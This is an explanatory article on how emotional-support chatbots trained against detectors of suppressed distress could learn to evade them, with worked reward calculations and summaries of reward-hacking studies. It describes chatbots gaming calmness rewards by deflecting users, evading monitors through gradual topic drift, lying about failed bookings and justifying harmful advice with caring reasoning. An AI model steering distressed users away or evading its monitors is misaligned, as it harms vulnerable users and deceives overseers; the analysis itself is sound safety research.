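# How Dialogue Models Trained Against Distress-Suppression Detectors Could Learn to Evade Them

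## Suppressed distress, resolved distress and training against a detector

A dialogue model is a language model that holds conversations. Developers who train one to support people in distress need a score for how well each conversation went, and an obvious one is how calm the user sounds. The model can raise this score by helping the user, but also by steering the user away from the problem until they stop mentioning it. To discourage such steering, developers can use detectors, which are programs that scan the transcript for signs of it and lower the score when they find any. But a model trained against a detector may learn to steer in ways the detector misses.

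### Two conversations that end calmly

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night. Her father went into hospital that morning, she has quarrelled with her sister about it, and she cannot sleep. The chatbot asks what frightens her most. She replies that she did not understand what the doctor told her and was ashamed to ask again. The chatbot helps her draft three questions for the morning, and she decides to take her sister along. She ends by writing that she now knows what to do and will try to sleep.

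Now suppose she sends the same first message, and the chatbot replies that her father is in good hands and offers a breathing exercise. She brings up the doctor. The chatbot says that worrying at night rarely helps and asks what music she likes to fall asleep to. She writes "ok, thanks" and logs off.

A program that reads only her last message will find no distress in either conversation. A program that averages over all her messages may rate the second one higher, since the first contains fear and shame. Yet only the first conversation helped her. It ended in *resolution*: her underlying distress, or her ability to cope with it, improved. The second ended in *suppression*: she stopped expressing distress while the distress itself remained. (This is stipulated for the example. With a real user, "ok, thanks" might come from someone who does feel better and wants to go to bed, and the transcript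 alone may not settle it.)

Psychologists have studied something similar in people for decades. James Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, defines expressive suppression as inhibiting emotional behaviour while feeling the emotion, and contrasts it with reappraisal, which means interpreting a situation differently to reduce its emotional force. Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, showed 120 students a one-minute close-up of an arm amputation. Forty just watched, forty were told to view it in a detached, technical way (reappraisal), and forty were told to let no feeling show (suppression). Both instructed groups showed less disgust than the students who just watched. The reappraisal group also felt less disgust, while the suppression group felt as much as the students who just watched and had more sympathetic activation, the bodily arousal that goes with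 stress.

Later work mostly agrees. *Psychological Resilience*, a review of research on regulating emotion, cites a meta-analysis in which suppression had a large effect on expression and no consistent effect on negative feeling. Suppression can reduce positive feeling, however. In *Hiding feelings*, Gross and Levenson (1997) had 90 women hide their reactions to sad, neutral and amusing films while 90 others just watched, and the women who hid their reactions reported less amusement. *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* (Trentini and Dan‐Glauser, 2024) found one personality profile for which neither suppression nor reappraisal brought relief.

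The people in these experiments were told to hide their feelings. Nobody told the woman in the second conversation to hide hers, but the chatbot's replies made it pointless for her to go on. In *How to Improve Others’ Emotions*, Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023) call it extrinsic suppression when one person signals to another to hide an emotion, either directly or by ignoring it. Their examples from conversations between students include "You'll get over it" and a listener who turns the subject to himself, though they allow that the listener may do this without meaning to. They also give reasons why extrinsic suppression might sometimes help, for instance by stopping two people from dwelling on a problem together, so a detector should not treat a change of subject as harmful in itself. However, *Smiling won’t make you feel better* describes an experiment in which pairs of women who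 did not know each other discussed an upsetting topic. Those who suppressed their expressions reported more negative emotion than the others, and blood pressure rose in both partners.

From here on, "suppression" has a broader meaning than Gross's and covers both users who try to hide their distress and users who have merely given up on getting help. The laboratory findings support the view that outward calm is weak evidence of inner calm, but they do not measure how often chatbot users fall silent while still distressed.

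### Policies, rewards and the need for a proxy

A chatbot's *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each reply it might send next, based on the conversation so far. The full policy is far too large to write down, but a coarse version can be informative. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted user messages into five categories, including two kinds of distress, and chatbot replies into seven, then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message. Over four weeks of weekly conversations with 110 people, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. Nobody was training the model during the study, so this decline is not evidence of what a model learns from a reward.

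Reinforcement learning is a way of changing a policy by trial and score. The model writes several replies to the same conversation, a scoring program gives each one a number, the *reward*, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring replies more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model this way, with 16 replies per conversation. Each reply has an advantage, which is its own reward minus the average reward of its group:

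A = r − (average r of the group)

A positive advantage raises the probability of that reply and similar ones, and a negative advantage lowers it. This repeats over thousands of conversations. Because nothing else about a reply enters the calculation, the update treats two replies with the same reward alike, even if they affected the person who read them differently.

Ideally, the reward would be the user's actual wellbeing, but no program can measure that directly. Distress only partly shows in text, and its course may take weeks to become clear. Much training also replaces the person with a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays someone in distress. Developers therefore use a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for wellbeing.

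Such proxies tend to rely on what the user writes. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) rates mood improvement on a five-point scale, giving a conversation four points if the user shows signs of relaxation or less negative emotion "through language or attitude". This criterion is reasonable, but it is roughly equivalent to judging Gross's students by their faces, and on that measure the students who hid their disgust looked better than those who just watched. Using a language model to estimate distress does not remove the problem. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) cautions that its distress estimates reflect the model's own interpretation and have no external validation.

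Researchers are interested in training on scores of this general kind. *MICA* (2026), which presents a method for training emotional-support models, lists several earlier projects that use reinforcement learning to improve users' emotional outcomes over a whole conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains on empathy criteria that change from turn to turn, warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

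### From a calm score to a detector in the reward

Suppose a developer rewards a model when the user's messages become calmer. During training, some of the model's replies help the user and others deflect. Where deflection produces calm messages faster, training makes it more common. This is *first-order gaming*, which means raising a wellbeing score by suppressing expressed distress. Developers of support chatbots already know about individual deflecting behaviours. *DIAL* (2025) gives examples from a list of more than 35 kinds of chatbot failure, including language that minimises a user's struggle and attempts to wrap up a session just after the user has shared something sensitive.

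Third, the developer notices and adds a detector to the reward. It might flag replies that move away from what the user disclosed, rate how personal and specific the user's messages are, or flag brief, deferential answers such as "ok, thanks". In the simplest arrangement a flag costs a fixed amount:

reward = calm score − penalty × (1 if the detector flags the conversation, otherwise 0)

Baldo and colleagues use a formula of this form, but they replace the calm score with a learned quality score, set the penalty to 0.5, and sum over many flags. Fourth, training continues on the new reward and the policy adapts to it.

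The result of the fourth step depends on which replies the model happens to write. The table uses invented numbers for three possible replies to the woman whose father is in hospital. The penalty is 0.5.

| Reply | Calm score | Flag? | Advantage without detector | Advantage with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the subject at once | 0.9 | yes | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| Asks what frightens her most | 0.5 | no | −0.23 | −0.07 |
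| Drifts from her father to sleep to breathing | 0.8 | no | +0.07 | +0.23 |

Without the detector, training favours both evasive replies. With it, training no longer favours the abrupt change of subject, as the developer intended. But the question about her fear still has a negative advantage, and the gradual drift has a larger positive advantage than before. Continued training on groups like this one leads to *second-order gaming*, in which the model keeps suppressing distress but passes the detectors added to catch it.

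The detector could also have worked. Without the third reply in the group, the rewards are 0.4 for changing the subject and 0.5 for asking about her fear, so training favours the question. The outcome depends on whether the model ever produces suppression that the detector misses, and on how poorly honest engagement scores for calmness. The two outcomes can look the same to the developer, since the detector raises fewer flags in both.

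### Goodhart's law, and why no intention is necessary

The pattern is much older than language models. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a relationship found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control. Most people know *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A teaching text from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth, and couples respond by marrying without rings or having children without marrying.

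In ordinary conversations, calm messages from users go together with feeling better, but that link weakens once training selects replies for the calm messages they bring about. The same problem applies to the detector. Short, deferential answers may be a fair sign of withdrawal in the transcripts on which a developer tests it. After training has penalised every reply that led to such an answer, the absence of these answers is weaker evidence that a user has not withdrawn.

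A model could learn to game a detector without planning to. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model on the learned quality score alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Replies with that opening scored a little better, so training made them more common. A habit of deflecting could spread in the same way, because replies vary and training favours those that score higher.

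A model's stated reasons might not reveal the habit either. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, including some who wanted encouragement for drug use or violence. The chatbots learned to give that encouragement within a few rounds, even though the starting model had already had safety training. When asked to reason privately before replying, a trained model almost always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's wellbeing. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. It would therefore be unwise to treat caring language in a model's reasoning as a sign that the model is not suppressing distress.

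### What experiments have and have not tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a dialogue model against a topic-shift, disclosure-depth or compliance-reply detector and then measured whether suppression continued. Second-order gaming of these detectors is therefore a prediction based on measurements from other training setups and on theory about imperfect rewards. Applying either to distressed users is an inference.

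The nearest experiment is the counselling study by Baldo and colleagues, which scored replies using a model of clinical psychologists' preferences. When they trained on that score alone, it kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate test of mental-health support, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39 by the end of training. The researchers then had a language model inspect the replies every few steps, write penalties for bad habits that seemed to be earning reward, and pass them to a judge model that checked every reply. With these penalties, the final MindEval result was 3.84. So penalties in the reward can help, at least when they are regularly revised.

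A fixed repair did worse. The researchers retrained the quality score on about 15,000 new pairs of replies that exposed the known bad habits, then trained a policy on the result. The policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell, and the bad habits that now earned reward were mostly different. This is the finding that bears most directly on second-order gaming, but the habits were things like asking several questions in one reply, and the study did not measure whether anyone's distress was suppressed.

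Williams and colleagues saw something closer to evasion in a booking task. Their chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. When a judge model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. In therapy conversations, the same kind of filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. The study did not report a similar switch to subtler tactics in the therapy conversations.

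Smaller observations also support this. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), adding a measure of length to stop some simple exploits introduced others. *hacktrace* (2026), which concerns code generation, describes the general mechanism as a feedback loop, because training on a monitor's output changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that penalising whatever a monitor flagged often taught a coding model to evade the monitor, though better-designed monitoring reduced the problem.

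## How the three detectors score a conversation

Whether a model can evade a detector depends on which text the detector takes as input and what it computes. The *topic-shift detector* compares the chatbot's replies with the user's messages, while the *disclosure-depth detector* and the *compliance-reply detector* score only the user's messages. Developers could build all three from measures that researchers already use for other purposes, and each detector makes mistakes even when no model has been trained against it.

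### One message, two conversations

Suppose a user writes: "My dad died in March and I still can't sleep. I keep thinking I should have called."

In a conversation where the chatbot openly deflects, it offers condolences, says that staying positive helps, and asks whether the user has plans for the summer. The user answers, "Not really. I just feel bad about the call." The chatbot advises against dwelling on it and recommends a comedy series. The user writes "ok, thanks".

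In an engaging conversation, the chatbot asks what the user would have wanted to say on the phone. The user answers, "That I wasn't angry any more. We argued at Christmas and I kept putting it off." The chatbot suggests that the missed call may hurt so much because of the argument, and asks whether anyone else knows about it. The user writes, "No, I've never told anyone. I might tell my sister."

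### Topic shift

The cheaper kind of topic-shift detector relies on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the embedding of the user's message and r the embedding of the reply, the score is one minus their cosine similarity:

topic shift = 1 − (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

Here u · r means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u as a vector. The score is 0 when u and r point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

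Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabelled entries, but a simplified one could have three, for bereavement, sleep and holidays. The user's message might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). A question about summer plans, (0, 0, 1), scores 1, and a reply about the father's death, (1, 0, 0), scores 0.2. A list of tips for falling asleep, (0, 1, 0), scores only 0.4, although it ignores the missed call as completely as the summer question does. The formula measures shared subject matter, so a reply that only repeated the user's message would get the best possible score, 0.

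The developer also has to choose a cut-off. *TIAGE* (2021), a benchmark for detecting topic changes in dialogue, includes a classifier that reports a shift when the similarity is below 0.25, or a topic-shift score above 0.75. That cut-off may not suit another embedding or kind of conversation. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) compared posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts with the replies to them. The similarity averaged 0.41 for replies by forum members and 0.47 for replies by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, so the topic-shift scores would be 0.59 and 0.53. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag the average reply from either. The lowest similarity, 0.36, came from the model with the shortest replies, which averaged 39 words. A brief, kind reply might therefore be flagged as deflection, though the study did not test whether length was the cause.

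The other kind of detector gives the conversation to a language model, the judge, and asks it for a label. *Def-DTS* (2025) uses five labels. Commenting on what came before, answering a question and developing a topic into a related sub-topic do not count as shifts, while introducing a different topic and changing the topic completely do. If one person says that pets are cute and the other replies that they have heard huskies are hard to look after, the topic has developed but not shifted.

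Judges can disagree about where one topic ends and another begins. In *MP2D* (2024), GPT-4 did markedly worse at this task than the older GPT-3.5, because it was more sensitive to changes and divided conversations into finer topics. Both models are out of date, but developers would still need to tell a more capable judge which division they want. The grieving user's topic could be the father, the sleeplessness or the guilt about the call.

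A narrower test, whether the reply takes up what the user disclosed, may work better. The judge in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) scores each reply from 1 to 10 on how well it engages with the user's details. It gives 1 to 3 to generic replies that overlook the user's key points, and no score when the user's message, such as a goodbye, doesn't call for engagement.

It also helps to label each thing a reply does separately. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit of replies to users with suicidal thoughts, used a judge to record whether each reply contained a referral, asked a safety question, or engaged with the user beyond checking for risk. A grieving user may benefit from the number of a bereavement service, and a detector that treats every referral as a change of subject would penalise giving it. Before the audit began, the judge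 matched the researchers' referral and safety-question labels on all 16 test items, but this check did not cover the engagement label, which a topic-shift detector would need most.

### Disclosure depth

Psychotherapy researchers have rated the depth of what clients say since the 1960s, when Eugene Gendlin developed the seven-stage *Experiencing Scale*. At stage 1, the client talks in a general, impersonal way and avoids feelings. *Depth of emotional experiencing and outcome in therapy with young people* (Geyer, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a client at stage 7 as steadily aware of present feelings, with each new insight leading to further exploration. Raters consider only the client's words and report either the most common stage in a session (the modal score) or the highest (the peak score).

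Coders need upwards of 20 hours of training, and rating a 50-minute session by hand takes them about two hours. Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, therefore gave ChatGPT 79 transcripts to rate from the scale's training manual, with the therapist's words removed. The best compromise between accuracy and effort was a small OpenAI model with five worked examples in its instructions. Its intraclass correlation with the manual's ratings was about 0.7 for both modal and peak scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its ratings were off by 0.7 to 0.8 of a stage on average.

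These figures may overstate the model's ability, since the manual is public and could have been in its training data. They also varied between phases of the study. GPT-4o with seven examples reached 0.77 for modal scores in one phase and 0.57 in another, where the researchers had chosen the examples differently. The tests date from early 2025, so current models may well do better, but a reward that relied on this scale would need its own check against human raters.

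Ratings of *self-disclosure* are simpler and suit single messages. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of chatbot use, a language model gave each message three scores from 1 to 3, for information, thoughts and feelings. "I'm 25, and I work at a local bakery" gets 2 for information, whereas a message about years of insomnia and several medications gets 3. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) combines judgments of these three kinds into one number:

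- depth = 0 if the message contains no self-disclosure
- depth = 1 if it contains some, all of it shallow
- depth = 2 if exactly one kind is deep
- depth = 3 if two or three kinds are deep

The grieving user's first message would probably score 3. The death and the sleeplessness are deep personal information, and "I keep thinking I should have called" is a deep thought about the user's own conduct. A developer could score a conversation by averaging the depth of every user message except the first, which the chatbot had no influence on.

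Models apply such rubrics fairly consistently. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), GPT-4o and two people rated 54 spoken answers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.68 for information, 0.75 for thoughts and 0.66 for feelings. That is enough to compare groups of conversations, but the score for any single conversation could be wrong. Some rubrics also discard context. The judge in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) is given one utterance at a time, so its score could not reflect that "the call" refers to a dead father.

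Self-disclosure differs from experiencing. Someone who recounts a death, a divorce and a diagnosis in the flat tone of a medical history could earn a 2 or even a 3 under the *Beyond Small Talk* rule, while a rater using the Experiencing Scale would look for whether the person was exploring any feeling about those events. Yim and colleagues told the model to skip short utterances such as "OK" and "No" when scoring with the Experiencing Scale, so "ok, thanks" would not lower the deflecting conversation's score. To catch such replies, a developer would have to count them as zeros or leave them to the compliance-reply detector.

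The main reason to use depth is that it correlates with better outcomes in therapy. Geyer and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 10 studies and 406 clients that found a correlation of −0.25 between scores on the Experiencing Scale and symptoms afterwards, meaning that clients with greater depth tended to have fewer symptoms. Yim and colleagues cite −0.19 from the same meta-analysis for outcomes that clients reported themselves. Squaring these correlations shows that depth accounts for about 6% and 4% of the variation in outcomes. Geyer and colleagues advise caution because many researchers in this field favour emotion-focused therapy.

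Geyer and colleagues' study followed 60 pupils, aged 13 to 16, through school counselling in London. Peak depth in the sixth session accounted for 11.6% of the variance in how much their distress changed, after allowing for distress at the start. Depth in the first session did not predict improvement, and a one-off chatbot conversation resembles a first session more than a sixth. The study also included only pupils who attended at least seven sessions. Its results are correlations from therapy with human counsellors, where depth might help people recover, or recovering people might find it easier to talk. They give little reason to expect that a chatbot would help someone merely by getting them to write deeper messages.

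A fall in depth can be harmless. A user who has worked out what to do may finish with "I'll ring her tomorrow", and someone asking for a clinic's opening hours has no reason to disclose anything.

### Compliance replies

The compliance-reply detector borrows from research on *ruptures*, moments when the working relationship between therapist and client comes under strain. The standard instrument is the Rupture Resolution Rating System, or 3RS. It distinguishes confrontation, in which clients move against the therapist by complaining or rejecting suggestions, from withdrawal, in which they move away. Three of its withdrawal markers are especially relevant here:

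- **Minimal response:** the client goes silent or gives very short answers to something meant to start or continue a discussion.
- **Denial:** the client says nothing is wrong when something is.
- **Deferential or appeasing behaviour:** the client goes along with the therapist without really agreeing.

"ok, thanks" could be an example of any of these, or simply politeness. A crude detector could flag every reply below five words, or every reply on a list of stock phrases. A better one would give a language model the marker definitions and the conversation so far. In both cases the score could be a proportion:

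compliance = (user replies that show withdrawal) / (all user replies after the first message)

Künsch, Fürer and colleagues (2023), in *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy*, examined 516 ruptures in the treatment of 22 adolescents and found that minimal response was the most frequent marker. They trained a program to detect minimal responses using only the pauses in the audio. Given one stretch with the marker and one without, the program would rank the stretch with the marker higher about 89% of the time. The most informative pauses came between two stretches of the therapist's speech, which suggests that the therapist had waited for an answer and then given up. A text chat has no equivalent, because a user who takes four minutes to reply may be distressed or just busy with something else.

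Trained people can apply the 3RS reliably to whole sessions, with agreement of 0.85 to 0.98 in its validation study. Short excerpts are harder to rate reliably. In *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses*, coders rated the intensity of ruptures every 30 seconds instead of the intended five minutes, and their agreement was 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for withdrawal. A six-message chatbot conversation gives coders about as little evidence as one of those 30-second excerpts.

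### How well language models recognise withdrawal

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) compared versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 22 mental health experts, some still in training. The researchers wrote 21 chatbot conversations of about five turns each, based on the 3RS manual, and gave each a reference label. All three models chose the correct broad category out of six every time, and the correct specific marker out of 14 in 90.5% to 100% of cases. The experts chose the correct broad category in 73.4% of their responses and the correct specific marker in 55.8%.

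These results don't show that the models are better than clinicians at noticing withdrawal. Each label is the marker the writers meant to portray, and the models mostly quoted an explicit phrase and matched it to a definition. The experts considered how the conversation had developed and what was missing from it, and often thought that several labels were possible. In one conversation the label was defensiveness, a form of confrontation, but all seven experts who read it chose minimal response, so the text probably supports both readings. Experts who knew the 3RS well also matched more of the broad categories than those who did not (80.2% against 63.5%), so the test partly measured familiarity with the system.

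All 21 conversations contained a rupture, so the study could not measure how often these models would detect withdrawal in a user who was content.

In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (November 2026), Chai, Yang and colleagues measured false alarms, though with simulated clients. They generated 228 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on a client's thoughts and habits, with one language model playing the client and another the counsellor. A hidden variable recorded whether the client was at ease, slightly strained (a micro rupture) or clearly hurt (a major rupture). A third model, the observer, had to infer the client's state from the dialogue.

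The observer works through a fixed list of steps before it gives a label. It quotes possible signs of strain from the client's latest reply, compares the reply with how this client usually talks, and considers an innocent explanation. Words like "fine" or "I guess" do not count as signs on their own. The observer then decides whether the reply has *usable content*, meaning the example, thought, feeling or other detail the counsellor asked for. It labels the rupture micro if the strained client still gives some usable content, and major if the client gives none.

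Chai and colleagues also give a rule for when a rupture is over. It continues if the counsellor reassures the client, moves on or makes the task easier, and even if the counsellor checks in but the client does not really respond. It ends when the client gives usable content again or talks openly about what went wrong. If the deflecting chatbot answered "ok, thanks" with praise for the user's strength, the rupture would continue under this rule. It would end if the user returned to the missed call, or wrote that the comedy recommendation had felt like a brush-off.

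This rule improves on counting short replies because it looks at what the user contributes and ignores how soothing the chatbot sounds. But it assumes that the counsellor asks about things that matter. If the chatbot asks which comedies the user likes and the user names three, the user has supplied what the chatbot asked for, so the rule, read literally, counts the rupture as over. A detector for suppressed distress would have to require content about the trouble the user disclosed.

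The observer caught 57 of 59 major ruptures (96.6%) and 95 of 117 micro ruptures (81.2%) within two turns. Outside ruptures, it raised a false alarm on 29 of 5,635 occasions (0.5%). In one of its misses, a simulated daycare worker felt that the counsellor had turned from her self-criticism to her job performance, and answered, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state was already a micro rupture, but she had given a partial answer and the observer didn't flag it. It flagged a rupture one reply later, when she wrote "Never mind" and called herself bad at her job.

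Strain would be harder to detect in real users. In the simulation, a clearly hurt client was instructed to withhold all usable content until the counsellor openly addressed what had happened, so the observer's rule for major ruptures matched the clients' instructions almost by construction. Chai and colleagues caution that their simulated clients show strain more clearly than real ones and warn against extrapolating the detection rates to real counselling.

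### Scores for the two conversations

The table applies the three detectors to the grieving user's conversations. All the numbers and cut-offs are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Openly deflecting | Engaging | Flag if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic shift by embedding, average of two replies | 0.88 | 0.48 | above 0.70 |
| Topic shift by judge | 2 of 2 replies | 0 of 2 replies | any reply |
| Disclosure depth, average of two later user messages | 0.5 | 2.5 | below 1.5 |
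| Compliance replies | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | half or more |

For depth, "I just feel bad about the call" counts as a shallow feeling and scores 1, and "ok, thanks" scores 0. In the engaging conversation, the argument and the regret about putting off the call are two deep kinds of disclosure, so it scores 3. The last message has one deep kind, the secret about the argument, so it scores 2.

All three detectors flag the deflecting conversation and none flags the engaging one, as a developer would hope in such a blatant case. However, the scores measure how the two parties talked, not whether the user's problem was resolved, so the user may still lie awake that night after the engaging conversation.

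### False alarms

People sometimes change the subject because they want to. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, includes a scenario in which a simulated older adult discloses childhood abuse in the first message and turns to a worry about paying for medication two messages later. One chatbot followed this lead and helped with bank paperwork, and the judge approved. Another brought up the abuse again four turns after the user had left it, which counts as a failure in the benchmark. In ten further runs of the scenario, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro did this three times.

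A topic-shift detector that compares every reply with the user's first disclosure would wrongly flag the help with paperwork and pass the unwelcome return to the abuse. Comparing each reply with the user's latest message avoids this error but makes it easier for a chatbot to change the subject gradually. A judge could instead record who changed the subject first, but this can also mislead, since a user may turn to money because the chatbot's response to the abuse was so poor.

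A single conversation with the grieving user could cause the same problem for all three detectors. If the second message had been "Can we talk about something else? I just want to laugh tonight," a considerate chatbot would recommend the comedy series. Its reply would be far from the first message, the user's next messages would probably be light, and the conversation might well end with "ok, thanks".

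Short replies can also be a matter of character or custom. One clinician in Lee and colleagues' study said that a conversation full of brief answers might show disengagement, but that if the client always talked like that, "it wouldn't be a type of rupture". Chai and colleagues' observer allows for this by comparing clients' replies with their own earlier ones. Early in a session, when there are few earlier replies, it relies on the client's intake form and tends to report no change. A chatbot usually has no intake form for a new user, and if the user was guarded from the first message, comparing replies will not show it. A deferential reply is also weak evidence of withdrawal in cultures where people show respect by agreeing and saying little about themselves. Lee and colleagues' study can't be used to correct for this because, as they note, their experts all came from one country's medical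 and cultural practice.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if suppression is uncommon. Suppose suppression occurs in 5 of every 100 conversations, and the detector flags 4 of those 5 but also a tenth of the other 95. Only 4 of its 13 or 14 flags are then correct. In training, each wrong flag lowers the reward for a conversation in which the chatbot may have done what the user wanted. A model that is often penalised for letting grieving users change the subject could learn to keep leading them back to the death.

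## Why training can favour evasion over engagement

A detector affects training only by changing rewards. Whether a penalty makes a chatbot more helpful therefore depends on how the new reward ranks all the replies it might write, including ones the developer didn't anticipate.

### The size of the penalty

A detector will flag some conversations of a given style and pass others. If the calm score runs from 0 to 1 and each flag costs a fixed penalty, as before, the average reward for a style is

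average reward = calm score − w × (chance of a flag)

where w is the penalty weight. The table compares three styles, with invented numbers. In open deflection, the chatbot changes the subject at once. In *smoothed deflection*, it leads the user away from the trouble in steps too small for the detector to flag reliably. In engagement, it helps with the trouble, and the user sounds less calm because they are still talking about it.

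| Style | Calm score | Chance of a flag | Reward at w = 0 | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 3 | Reward at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open deflection | 0.80 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.35 | −1.90 | −2.80 |
| Smoothed deflection | 0.75 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Engagement | 0.60 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With no penalty, open deflection earns the most. A weight of 0.5 makes it the worst of the three, as the developer intended, but smoothed deflection now earns 0.125 more than engagement. Engagement only comes out ahead when

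0.60 − 0.05w > 0.75 − 0.10w

which means w > 3. In general, the weight has to exceed the evasive style's advantage in calmness divided by its extra chance of a flag, which here is 0.15 / 0.05.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the detector separates the two styles. If it flagged smoothed deflection 30% of the time, any weight above 0.6 would be enough. At 6%, the weight would have to exceed 15. At 5%, the same rate as for engagement, no weight would be enough. Below 5%, raising the weight would penalise engagement more than smoothed deflection.

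The developer could set the weight to 4, but engagement would then lead by only 0.05, and a single flag would subtract four times the whole range of the calm score. At that weight, the reward mostly measures how rarely the detector flags a style. For example, reciting a helpline number and wishing the user well might score 0.50 for calmness with a 1% chance of a flag. The average reward for that style would be 0.46, which is higher than engagement's 0.40.

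Penalties have had mixed results with coding models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns, as Wong and colleagues do, that a penalty can teach a model to evade the monitor. In *hacktrace*, however, a strong penalty reduced cheating to a few per cent of passing solutions. That detector reads the model's internal states while the model writes, and it stayed accurate as the model changed, so it still flagged cheating far more often than honest work. Detectors that read only a transcript may not stay as accurate. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), penalising what a model openly says need not change what it does.

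### Why the early results can look good

Engagement can become more common for a while even if another style gets a higher reward, because a reply's advantage depends on what else the model currently writes. Suppose the chatbot starts training by engaging in 50% of conversations, deflecting openly in 45% and using smoothed deflection in 5%. At a weight of 0.5, the average reward is 0.48. Engagement is 0.095 above this average, so training makes it more common. Smoothed deflection is 0.22 above the average, but is still too rare for the developer to notice.

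As open deflection disappears, the average reward rises. If each style's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage, engagement climbs from 50% to about 70% of conversations. At that point the average reward reaches 0.575, engagement no longer has an advantage, and smoothed deflection gradually replaces it. The share of conversations that the detector flags falls from about 44% to 15% at engagement's peak, and ends at 10%. A developer who watched only the flags and the reward would not see that engagement had begun to decline.

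This calculation uses invented numbers, but researchers have seen the same order of events elsewhere. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) write that models trained on learned scores of human preference typically improve at first, then exploit weaknesses in the score. They attribute these weaknesses partly to the scoring model having learned to reward features, such as length, that don't reliably reflect what people prefer.

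### True quality, bias and noise

If a language model acts as the judge, its weaknesses are harder to list than those of a formula. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the reply does its job. Bias is the judge's systematic preference for other features, such as length or flattery. Noise is random error, which makes the judge score some replies too high and similar ones too low. Noise should mostly cancel out over thousands of updates, but bias keeps pushing the model in one direction. Wang and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as a period of training in which the average bias in the scores rises while average true quality stays level or falls.

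Nobody can normally observe a reply's true quality, so the researchers added a chosen bias to the scoring. One judge scored each reply against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the task. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the score if the reply had it. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one feature at a time, first on following instructions and then on answering health questions.

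In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Training on health questions without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

Hacking began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often the hacked feature, such as blessings or self-praise, accompanied good replies at the start. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful reply divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On health questions, blessings had an odds ratio of 1.02, meaning they were about equally common in both, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.57, and hacking began at step 460. They attribute this pattern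 to training reinforcing a feature along with the good replies that contain it.

After that, how quickly a habit spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. Qwen3-4B produced the special format only 66% of the time when the prompt explicitly required it, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features, and the format habit spread most slowly. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 made almost no difference to the speed of spread.

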